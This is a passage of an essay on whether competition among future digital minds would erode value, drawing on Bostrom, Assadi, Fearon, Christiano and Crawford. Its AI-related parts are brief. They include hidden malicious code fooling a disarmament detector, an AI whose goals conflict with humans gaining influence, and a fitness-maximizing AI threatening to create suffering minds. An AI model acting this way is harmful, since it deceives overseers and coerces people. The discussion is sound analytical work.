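A simpler reason for trusting competition is that it has worked so far. Evolution turned mindless replicators into creatures that think and feel, and culture has since made many people rich. The Panglossian view is that we can trust this to continue. Bostrom has two objections to it.

We would see a record of success even if success were very rare. Suppose that on one theory life produces intelligent observers on 90 percent of the planets where it begins, and on another it does so on 0.1 percent. On either theory, everyone who looks back sees a history in which life produced intelligent observers, because the other planets have no one to look back. Seeing such a history therefore doesn't favour either theory. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. Some philosophers would dispute the conclusion, because they think our existence is itself evidence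 for theories with more observers.

The effect can also explain why there is intelligent life, since nobody could ask the question without it, but it doesn't explain recent progress such as antibiotics or the abolition of slavery. Bostrom's other objection does apply to that progress. Even if progress up to now had been nearly inevitable, the conditions behind it, such as slow reproduction, might be temporary.

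Hanson expects the growth of the last few centuries to end, so he is not a Panglossian in the simple sense. But he relies on an older record, that of creatures who were well adapted to their hard lives. Bostrom's second objection applies to this record too, because whatever made enjoyment useful to those creatures may not make it useful to their successors.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he argues that human values themselves evolved through Malthusian competition, the struggle that results when populations grow until resources run short, so a model in which such competition only destroys value must be wrong somewhere. He also thinks that spare resources tend in practice to produce drift, whereas Alexander sees them as a protection against multipolar traps. Millidge's argument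 refutes the claim that competition can never produce anything good, but it can't show that competition would do so again among minds that copy themselves and trade parts.

### Would joy and play still pay?

The Panglossian's best hope may be that the things we value will stay useful. Much of what people enjoy looks wasteful, but waste can be informative. A peacock's huge tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can survive with, so peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Biologists call this costly signalling.

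This kind of signalling works because the same display burdens some senders more than others. Suppose a display brings a benefit of 3, and growing and carrying it is a burden of 1 for a healthy bird and 5 for a sickly one. The healthy bird gains 2 by displaying and the sickly bird would lose 2, so only healthy birds display and others can trust the signal. Humans may joke, dance and write poetry partly to show off their minds in this way. States show off too, by building monuments and even landing people on the Moon. If advanced creatures also need to prove their qualities, art, play or perhaps consciousness might survive as a signal.

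Bostrom grants that this is possible but gives three reasons for doubt. One is that many of nature's displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they can reproduce by copying. This seems the weakest of the three, because copied minds would still want to impress allies, employers and enemies.

Direct inspection could also replace display. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. In the example, an auditor who took 0.1 from a healthy bird to certify its health would save it nine-tenths of the resources it uses on display, and a sickly bird still couldn't get the certificate. Once audits were available, creatures that kept displaying would be wasting resources. But audits require an honest auditor and someone willing to be inspected, so displays might last longest between rivals with secrets to keep.

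Finally, many displays have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men show their toughness in gang fights. Bostrom says that future signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. A signal has to be hard to fake but doesn't have to be enjoyable, so this point holds even if costly signalling lasts forever, which probably makes it his strongest.

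Consciousness might also survive because it helps a mind work well. It evolved, which suggests that it was useful or came along with something that was. According to global workspace theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. If that is right, a mind that had to combine many skills might be conscious because of how it combined them, and selection would tend to preserve that way of combining them.

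There is also evidence that some tasks don't need awareness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they say they can't see. They do much worse than people with normal sight, so this doesn't show that awareness is useless. Neither consideration settles what the most efficient artificial mind would be like, because both concern brains that evolved under biological limits. An artificial mind might do without something that is very useful to those brains, just as planes fly without feathers.

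Even if feelings stayed useful, they might not be pleasant. Assadi suggests that digital minds might work better because they enjoy their work more, or because they are more afraid of doing it badly. Selection would favour whichever feeling made them more productive.

Play has a clearer use, since young animals seem to practise skills through it, and curious adults sometimes discover better ways of doing things. But an upload could be copied from an adult who was already trained, and one curious mind could share its discoveries with billions of others. Hanson also expects our distant descendants to know nearly everything worth knowing. If he is right, curiosity would be least useful in the future he thinks we could accept. Play may be much more likely to survive during a long period of rapid invention, when nobody yet knows which skills will matter.

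### Fitness and goodness

Assadi points out that selective fitness and moral desirability are different properties. They may well be related, since competition produced much of our world, which contains many good things. But it would be strange to assume they are perfectly correlated.

A rough model shows how much can depend on the correlation between fitness and goodness. In the model, there are a thousand possible ways of life, and both properties follow a bell curve. The fittest way of life will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average in fitness, and the best will be about as far above average in goodness. If the correlation is 0.3, the fittest can be expected to be only about 1 standard deviation above average in goodness. If it is zero, competition does no better than a random choice, and if it is −0.3, the winner can be expected to be about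 1 standard deviation worse than average. The numbers are invented, and the average way of life might itself be wonderful or horrible.

In this model, a positive correlation makes competition's winners better than most alternatives but far worse than the best. Whether that is good enough depends on the standard. Assadi notes that an evolutionary future that fell drastically short of what was possible could count as an existential catastrophe even if it wasn't bad. Hanson compares the future with the lives of our ancestors, and by that standard it could turn out quite well.

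Fitness isn't the same as goodness, so Hanson's side needs reasons beyond the winners' success to think that the fittest minds would enjoy their lives. So far it has mostly offered the example of humans and animals. Bostrom's side needs more than the difference between fitness and goodness to show that competition would eliminate everything valuable. It also has to compare competition with an actual singleton, whose rulers would choose by their own idea of what is good, which may also be only loosely correlated with goodness.

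Assadi gives another reason for caution about trying to stop value erosion, the permanent and drastic loss of potential through competitive pressure. He measures the problem's tractability by how much a serious effort would reduce the probability of value erosion. If competition shapes history as strongly as the pessimists believe, deliberate decisions shape it less, so an effort to create a singleton is less likely to succeed.

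## The view that several powers can protect what they value

Someone who fears a singleton does not have to accept whatever competition produces. Several independent powers might agree to restrain competition, or each might be so hard to attack that it could ignore its rivals. Guive Assadi's paper on evolutionary futures treats both possibilities as serious alternatives to a world government.

### Three routes to a chosen future

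Assadi argues that any one of three conditions could in principle stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that bring military or economic success but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination would let independent powers agree on the same bans and keep to them. A strong defensive advantage, meaning that it is much easier to hold resources than to seize them, would let each power live as it liked even if its rivals grew faster.

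A world government could come about by consent or by conquest. Today's international bodies mostly lack the means to use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that tries to build a bomb, but it can't send an army. Conquest would probably require one country to get far ahead of the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration might take China or the United States, each starting from roughly 15 percent, to 95 percent.

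Even 95 percent might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence. A world government would also have to last. Assadi points out that one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

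### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't supply any numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 60 percent chance that the powers fail to coordinate, and if they fail, a 50 percent chance that defence is not strong enough. Then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

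0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18.

The figure is "at least" 18 percent because a world government could form and still allow competition to continue, or form and then collapse. The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there were a 10 percent chance that one of these happened first, the figure would fall to about 16 percent.

The later probabilities depend on the earlier failures, so people can't multiply their ordinary estimates for each condition. If nobody has conquered the world, perhaps defence is strong. But if the powers have also failed to reach an agreement, perhaps attackers have the advantage, which would mean that defence is weak. Someone who gave more weight to the second consideration might raise the last probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which would increase the result to about 29 percent.

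Assadi concludes that people should rule out an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. They can have that confidence without being very confident in any particular condition. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding when the others had failed, the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future would be only 0.8 percent.

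The bound rests on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. Someone who thinks competition might happen to produce the future most people wanted anyway can reject that assumption. A future that nobody chose could also still be good, so 18 percent is not the probability of a disaster.

### Fishing without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only a state could stop people from ruining a resource they share, either by managing it or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often protect shared resources without either solution. Assadi uses one of her examples, the fishery at Alanya on the southern coast of Turkey.

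According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file that draws on fieldwork from the 1970s, the number of net fishermen grew after 1960 and they began to crowd the best sites. They set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish, and this led to severe conflicts. Over about fifteen years they worked out a better system for the roughly 100 fishermen and 45 small boats:

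1. Every September, those who want to fish meet in a coffee house. They agree on a list of named sites, spaced so that the nets don't interfere with one another.
2. They draw lots for their starting sites. If there are more boats than sites, some draw blanks and wait for their turn.
3. Each boat moves one site east every day until January. When the fish reverse their migration, the boats reverse direction too.

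Everyone therefore gets a turn at the best sites. Cheating is easy to detect, because the fisherman whose turn it is at a good site will show up and find the intruder. Cheats face social pressure, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The fishermen leave a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes, but it is not legally binding.

Kaivanto (2018) explains such lotteries with game theory. The draw is a shared signal, and no fisherman gains by going somewhere else as long as the others follow it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Kaivanto finds that these lotteries are fair and increase the fishery's total expected value, so the fishermen have good reason to keep them even without a ruler.

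Alanya shows that coordination without a ruler is possible, but not that it is reliable. Acheson (2011) notes that Ostrom also studied systems that failed, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. Alanya's fishermen also lived under a state. National law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements, and the state would presumably have imprisoned a fisherman who murdered his rivals. In addition, no fisherman could use one good season to take permanent control of the whole coast.

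States sometimes cooperate even though they have no police above them. Assadi cites the successful international campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That cooperation is closer to what a multipolar world would need, but it was much easier, because a country that gave up CFCs did not risk conquest by one that kept them.

### Why rational powers still fight

War destroys things, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops them from reaching one.

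Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal.

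One is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and determination that their rivals don't, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but it could hardly correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

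The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each like even better to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't solve the problem, because a dead man can't retaliate. An important difference in Alanya is that a fisherman who lost his place one morning could complain that afternoon.

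The size of this problem depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. In the example, suppose A's chance of winning is 75 percent if A strikes first but only 45 percent if B does. A will then want at least 65 to keep the peace, and B will want at least 45. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to share. Suppose instead that attackers are at a disadvantage, so that A has a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacks and a 70 percent chance if B attacks. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 will then keep the peace, a range twice as wide as the original. So better defences can help powers reach agreements, as well as survive without them.

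Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes wars by itself. He thinks fear of a rival's future strength has mattered more, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

This is a serious problem for protecting eudaemonic agents in a multipolar world. A power that protects them and a rival that cares only about growth could agree to share the world equally today. But in the earlier example the rival would be ten times as large after 460 years, and could demand a much bigger share. It might sincerely promise not to, but its later leaders could break the promise. The slower-growing power might therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has an even chance. A lasting agreement would have to bind the rival most firmly when it had the least need to cooperate.

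Some disputes are also over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because states can make side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. A coin toss could settle who gets the throne if both sides could trust the loser to accept the result.

A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that both obstacles, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. If the first state to do so could permanently dominate everyone else, its rivals would have little reason to trust promises it made beforehand.

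### Deposits, proofs and treaty machines

Several inventions might make promises easier to believe. Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow with a third party, which would keep the money if they cheated. Assadi suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. If a country could gain $50 billion by cheating and had an 80 percent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to be more than $62.5 billion to deter it.

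The escrow holder must be able to resist pressure from the country whose money it holds. Cryptographic escrow services, which don't depend on an ordinary bank, already exist, though people mostly use them for ransomware and other crimes. Escrow seems much better suited to limiting emissions than to preventing a race for supremacy. No deposit would be large enough to deter a country that expected to control the world, and if it succeeded, it could probably take its deposit back.

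Verification addresses the problem of private information. The United States might want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the obvious proof would help an enemy find its submarines. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi thinks something like it might one day let states reveal only the facts that matter for bargaining. Lie detectors could similarly show how determined a leader was, but current ones are not very reliable. He also warns that technology might improve deception more than honesty.

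A more ambitious idea, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together. These robots would enforce an agreement on their own, so that a state couldn't break it later even if it wanted to. This is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, but the rivals would have to trust a machine that their enemies had helped design.

The Underhanded C Contest suggests how hard this could be. Entrants write a program that looks harmless to experts who read the code but does something malicious. In 2015 the organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, on a disarmament scenario. Two states had agreed to use a detector that would compare an object with a known warhead and output only "yes" or "no". A state that could fool the detector would get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes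 the detector analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

The winning trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites on this point, adds that people could still be deceived despite such proofs, because they could misinterpret what the program was supposed to do. One contest can't show that joint engineering is hopeless. But this contest involved a short program with a simple task, and a robot army that had to interpret a treaty for a thousand years would offer many more places to hide a trick.

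Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid all this by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to understand and change as our brains are for us.

### When there is plenty for everyone

It might be possible to make cheating less attractive instead of harder. Assadi, citing the engineer Eric Drexler among others, discusses the argument that great wealth would make sharing a small sacrifice. A second million dollars usually improves someone's life much less than the first, so rich people have less reason to risk everything to become richer.

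Suppose two sides could fight over everything, each with an even chance of winning. The winner gets it all, and the loser is left with 1 unit, enough to survive. Suppose also that their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. If there are 100 units in total, a side should prefer any guaranteed share above about 10 percent to a fight. If there are a million units, it should prefer any guaranteed share above about 0.1 percent, so both sides would accept almost any split.

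But wealth also increases what a winner can take. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that people still become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi notes that this is true of human psychology now but may change.

It is especially doubtful that abundance would make the agents that worry Bostrom willing to share. A fitness-maximizer that valued every unit equally would give up an even chance of getting everything only in exchange for about half of the total, whether the total was a hundred units or a million. Abundance might help humans share with other humans, but selection could favour agents that always want more.

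Assadi also considers whether people's values might converge. Many political disagreements may really be about what works, and better evidence could resolve those. People might discover objective moral facts, if there are any, as they discover physics. Even if there are none, careful reflection might still lead most people to similar conclusions. These are possibilities, but none seems dependable enough to replace the means of enforcing an agreement.

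### Keeping out of reach

If defense had a strong enough advantage over attack, the powers wouldn't have to agree on anything to protect what they value. Assadi's historical example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents but couldn't reach the most remote islands until ships improved, so the islanders could keep their way of life even though farming would have supported more people.

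The example also suggests that a defensive advantage has to survive new inventions, since the protection ended when navigation improved. Even before then, the islanders kept only their islands while the farmers got the continents. On Bostrom's view, a similar outcome among digital minds would still be a disaster, because so much would go to others.

Good defences would also protect bad governments. Neighbours could no longer overthrow a dictator at little risk to themselves. Bryan Caplan counted overthrow by neighbours as one of the ways a totalitarian regime could end. But people in other countries would still be free, and the dictator's subjects might learn that a better life was possible.

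It is unclear whether technology will eventually favour defence. Assadi mentions that distance and the expansion of the universe might help defenders in space. A group might also compete hard until it was safe and only then live by its own values, but this would require people to give up a lot now for benefits in the far future.

### Is "only a singleton" true by definition?

Bostrom counts a permanent alliance between powers as a singleton, so a supporter of several powers would not refute him by answering that such an alliance could control evolution too.

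He introduces the alliance in what he calls a detour, where he imagines a general war over resources between eudaemonic agents and their more efficient competitors. When two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out, but advanced agents could form alliances, which plants can't. The war would probably not pit all the eudaemonic agents against all their competitors. Coalitions would bid for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won.

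Human allies often desert one another after a victory. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might use mind-scanning and technologies for controlling motivation to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, so that the winners could never turn on their eudaemonic partners. He calls the alliance a singleton because it would enforce basic laws on its members, have no outside rivals and prevent internal challenges. He thinks it would be better to create a singleton directly, since reaching safety through war would be risky and might kill many agents.

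Bostrom's definition of a singleton even covers a self-enforcing moral code. Alanya's fishermen have something like this for one stretch of coast. If the whole world followed similar customs, with no central police, he might have to call it a singleton.

Part of the claim therefore follows from the definition. Assadi also finds the boundary between a world government and strong coordination unclear. He isn't sure whether to call the loose confederation of American states from 1781 to 1789 one state or many, and he has the same doubt about a similar confederation of the whole world.

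The claim still implies that markets and local laws would fail, and either implication could be false. The claim itself would be false if defence were so strong that every power could safely ignore its rivals, because eudaemonic agents could then survive in a world that isn't a singleton under any reasonable definition. A more careful version is that unless defence is very strong, only lasting coordination among all the powers could protect eudaemonic agents. This is plausible and important, but it doesn't favour a world government over other forms of lasting coordination.

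Limited treaties are harder to classify. Suppose ten powers agree to limit how fast uploads may copy themselves and to inspect one another's computers, but each keeps its own army, taxes and laws. No single agency controls taxation or territory, so this doesn't look like a singleton. The treaty might still remove one of the fastest ways for a population to outgrow its rivals. Bostrom could reply that competition would move to something else, such as building more factories. If the powers then had to regulate every activity that affected growth, their treaty would gradually become a government.

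What people really disagree about is who should have the force, whether anyone can leave, and whether people can undo the arrangement later.

| Arrangement | Who has the force | Can a member leave? | Can people undo it? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | A central authority | Not without permission | Only if the authority allows it | Yes |
| Permanent alliance | The members together | No | Only if the members planned for this | Yes |
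| Treaty backed by deposits | Each member separately | Yes, but it loses its deposit | Yes | Probably not |
| Strong defensive advantage | Each power separately | There is nothing to leave | Each power can change its own policies | No |

A permanent alliance and a treaty backed by deposits both rely on several powers, but only the treaty would let members leave, which matters a great deal to someone who fears lasting tyranny. Members of a permanent alliance would be as trapped as subjects of a world state, and might be just as stuck with a moral mistake they made when they founded it. But the freedom to leave would also let a fast-growing power abandon the treaty's limits as soon as it was strong enough to do without its deposit.

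An arrangement that its members can leave cannot guarantee permanent protection, whatever it is called, because competition may resume. Ruling that out for good requires an arrangement that nobody can leave, which has most of the dangers of a singleton. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. That seems right for now, because people can correct a failed treaty more easily than a failed world state, but it is less clear that such a treaty could hold for millions of years.

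### Coordination on AI in 2026

Coordination on AI is still far from any of this. By late 2026 it consisted mainly of public calls to pace development, a voluntary White House accord that any company could abandon, and a dialogue between the United States and China. A dialogue can reduce misunderstandings about what each side has built and what it fears, but it does much less to make either side's commitments credible.

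In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI, and favour an internationally coordinated halt. A halt would need inspections good enough to find a hidden project, and a way to stop a country from restarting when it thought it could win. Governments that could lift the halt by agreement would still be separate powers with a treaty, but if they built a body that could enforce the halt on every country indefinitely, they would have gone a long way towards creating a singleton.

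## Whether good values slow growth

Bostrom's argument requires eudaemonic agents to grow more slowly than fitness-maximizers, which he assumes without arguing for it. The earlier growth example rests on the same assumption, since one side's holdings grow by 3 percent a year and the other's by 2. Eudaemonic agents might grow one percentage point more slowly because they spend 1 percent of their wealth each year on music, leisure and company instead of investing it. Or they might invest just as much but earn less, because a mind that likes to do its own thinking is less productive than a bundle of rented modules.

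The difference matters because people can postpone spending. Someone who loves music can skip this year's concerts, invest the ticket money, and hear more music later. If her mind is inefficient, she can't postpone that, although she may be able to hire a more efficient one.

### The case for patience

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, thinks it is a mistake to picture the future as a decline into cutthroat competition and loss of empathy. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first will gather resources as the second does, or join with others to stop him, and make people happy later, because she has no reason to start at once while he expands unchecked. Carl Shulman made a similar argument about the settlement of space in 2012.

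On this view, competition rewards patience. Investors who are willing to wait end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, and may use their political power to shape the next century's government instead of winning today's disputes. Christiano concludes that after a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people will be those who cared at the start what would happen in a thousand years.

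Christiano thinks that if future agents could plan properly and build successors that shared their goals, selection would not favor any goal over another. He offers two reasons why history has been different. First, animals don't choose a distant goal and work backwards from it, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives that had this effect. Human organizations have a similar weakness. A charity that values expansion for its own sake expands easily, but one that values it only as a means struggles to expand without compromising its aims. Second, parents and founders can't reliably pass on their values.

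The patient agents might not want anything good, but Christiano expects most of them to, because people thinking about the far future tend to express fairly generous wishes. He guesses that a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He is much less hopeful about self-interest. A population of minds that craved survival and felt no joy would have no selfish reason to change themselves, and he doubts that any law of nature makes productive people happy. He and Bostrom agree that selfish competition could produce a joyless world, but they disagree about whether anyone would still have the wealth and the desire to make something better.

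### Market selection

Economists have a precise version of the claim that patience wins. Suppose a trader values spending *c* in year *t* at β^*t* × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the value she puts on spending *c* now, and β, her discount factor, is a number below 1 that measures her patience. If β is 0.97, she values a pleasure next year at 97 percent of the same pleasure now.

Let *p*(*t*) be today's price for a unit of resources delivered in year *t*. Each trader buys such claims until the value of one more unit is in proportion to its price:

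β^*t* × *u*′(*c*) = μ × *p*(*t*),

where *u*′ is the value of a little more spending and μ is a constant for that trader. Dividing the patient trader's equation by the impatient trader's removes the price:

*u*′(patient spending) / *u*′(impatient spending) = constant × (β of impatient / β of patient)^*t*.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero. If total resources are limited, and people value an extra unit more and more as their spending approaches zero, this can happen only if the impatient trader's spending falls towards zero. In the simplest case, where *u* is the logarithm of spending, the ratio of patient to impatient spending is its starting value times (β of patient / β of impatient)^*t*.

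If two traders have logarithmic values and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97, the patient one spends 1 percent of her wealth each year and the impatient one spends 3 percent. If their spending is equal at the start, the patient trader spends 7.7 times as much as the other after a century, and 99 times as much after about 225 years. This gap comes from voluntary trades in which the impatient trader sells future resources to pay for present ones.

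The equations don't specify what traders buy, so the more patient trader's share would tend to one whether they spent on music or on copies of themselves. Economists call this process market selection, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied it in papers published in 1992 and 2006. The 2006 paper shows that patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on resources at any date and in any circumstances.

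If the traders have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the result above still holds. But mistaken beliefs can offset the advantage of patience. Suppose a fair coin is tossed every year, and the patient trader bets as if it had a 60 percent chance of landing heads while the impatient trader knows it is fair. The patient trader's error would almost exactly offset the advantage of having a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.97.

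### Fanatics and pure expanders

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that fanatics can be patient too. Religious extremists and ethnic supremacists may care very much about the next thousand years. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation, in which a group's share rises when the group grows faster than the average. If a decent long-term movement starts with 1 percent of the population and its annual growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, it would reach 5 percent after about 17 years and half after about 46. If there is also a fanatical group that starts with 0.2 percent but grows faster still, the decent movement may peak at about 20 percent and then decline while the fanatics keep gaining.

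Crawford doesn't think any fanatical group is likely to stay ahead permanently. Fanatics recruit well in times of fear, but decent people may recruit better in times of peace. He argues that nobody knows which will grow faster over the long run, so patience alone gives us little reason to be confident in a good future. This seems right, but it is an objection to Christiano's optimism more than to his claim about growth, because if patience is what matters, having good values doesn't itself put a group at a disadvantage.

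Fitness-maximizers are a harder test because they are as patient as possible and spend nothing on pleasure. Even a trader who spends only 1 percent of her wealth a year will fall behind them. At first sight this rescues Bostrom's premise, since a eudaemonic agent would have to give up concerts forever to keep pace.

But the agent doesn't have to give up everything. It could spend 1 percent of its wealth in the first year and multiply that percentage by 0.99 each year after (0.99 percent, then about 0.98 percent, and so on). Suppose each side starts with half of the total wealth and earns 3 percent a year.

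| Years from the start | Eudaemonic share, spending 1% of wealth every year | Eudaemonic share, spending a shrinking fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 35% |
| 460 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 27% |

The shrinking fractions add up to a finite total, so the agent's share settles at about 27 percent instead of falling to zero. The agent attends somewhat fewer concerts than the steady spender, but its spending still rises every year because its wealth grows faster than the fraction shrinks. Its spending never drops below about 37 percent of the steady spender's in the same year. Crawford proves that a group that always grows faster than its only rival ends up with nearly everyone. His proof assumes that growth rates depend on the current mix of groups, so it doesn't cover this case, where the gap in growth rates closes over time.

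The scheme needs expansion to continue, though not exponentially. It would work with a different schedule if resources grew more slowly, as they eventually must for settlers who can't travel faster than light. Once expansion stopped, an owner could spend each year's yield and keep all her property, as long as nobody could take it from her.

### Where the economics stops applying

That proviso is the biggest gap between the model and the world Bostrom describes. Traders in the model buy claims on resources centuries ahead, and those claims are always honored. Without secure property, some of what an agent saves may be stolen. If an agent faces a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, its discount factor of 0.99 effectively falls to about 0.97 (0.99 × 0.98). A risk shared equally by all agents would not change their relative positions. If only the eudaemonic agents faced it, they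 would lose ground because of theft and because they would sensibly spend more while they could.

Real markets are also far from complete. A person today can't buy insurance against conquest in the year 3000, or trade with powers that don't exist yet. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, people's attitudes towards spending can affect who survives, and the market may not favour those with accurate beliefs.

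Some good deeds also benefit rivals. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson gives the example of an altruist who builds a useful bridge or finds a useful invention. If this helps civilization but leaves the altruist's own kind with fewer descendants relative to others, that kind of altruism becomes rarer. He also argues that people who put less weight on reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a smaller part of the future. A patient altruist could reproduce now and help others later, but some help can't wait, especially if it prevents a catastrophe that would kill everybody. If she provides that help now, fitness-maximizers benefit without contributing.

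Finally, most people aren't nearly this patient. Assadi points out that such strategies work only if people will give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, which he considers uncertain. Even if eudaemonic life could survive this way, the survivors would be unusual people. Christiano accepts this, since he expects preferences about what happens to oneself, narrowly understood, to disappear eventually.

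### Stealing the expander's strategy

Christiano later applied the same idea to AI. His post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

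The assumption is that if an AI's goals conflict with ours, a group of humans with similar resources could match any plan it has for gaining influence over the distant future with a comparable plan that gains about as much. The influence would be flexible, so the humans could decide later what to do with it. If the AI controlled 1 percent of the world's resources, we could imagine dividing the humans who controlled the rest into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group did as well as the AI, humans would together keep about 99 percent of the influence.

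Christiano doesn't think the assumption always holds. He and his critics have discussed several exceptions, which are relevant to Bostrom's premise because in each one good values could be a handicap.

One reason good values might slow growth is that they are hard to specify. "Make more copies" is an easy goal to give a machine. Humans don't yet know what they will want in a million years, so a machine that works for them has to keep asking and leave their options open. Suppose it proposes a factory whose design none of its owners can understand. They must either trust it or do without the factory, while a rival machine that needs nobody's approval can build it. Critics have argued that this tension is fundamental, because a machine that defers to what its users want now can't compete as hard as one that pursues a fixed final goal. Christiano's side can answer that people may also have long-term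 wishes, including not to be overtaken, and that a helpful machine could act on them.

Threats are another exception. A rival that maximizes only its own fitness could threaten to create a billion suffering minds unless its demands were met. This would work only against an agent that cared about suffering, so the victim couldn't make the same threat in return.

Humans also have to stay alive. Food and air would be a trivial expense for a rich civilization, but human bodies are vulnerable to diseases that don't affect machines. This handicap comes more from biology than from good values, since a conscious upload with backups in many places would hardly suffer from it.

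Crawford adds that conscientious people are cautious. Someone who cares about the whole future has more to lose from a disastrous mistake, is more aware of how uncertain the consequences are, and may doubt that her present values are right. People with short-term aims can shape the long run almost by accident, as Crawford thinks Donald Trump did when he decided to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. He grants that good judgment and a willingness to compromise also bring influence, so it is not clear which group has more of it.

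These exceptions show that good values could slow growth in particular circumstances. But none gives a reason to expect a gap of a percentage point year after year, the kind of steady gap that reduces a share to nothing.

### Owning the workers

So far both sides have earned the same return. But Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers win by being better at their jobs, and patience doesn't make a human-like mind as good at accounting as a specialized module. A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether agents with stable values could survive among competitors without them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everybody else. That exception is large, because much of the case for a singleton concerns conquest. The reader then suggested that the agents with stable values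 that humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive as a singleton.

One answer to this worry is that a slow eudaemonic upload could own fast, mindless modules, rent them out and reinvest the profits. Its own poor arithmetic would cost it only the wages it might have earned, which matter less as its fortune grows. Similarly, a child with a trust fund may own part of a chip factory without being able to solder a wire. In Bostrom's story, the uploads that keep doing tasks themselves resemble hobbyists who grow vegetables or knit their own cardigans. If these uploads are rich, they can continue for a very long time.

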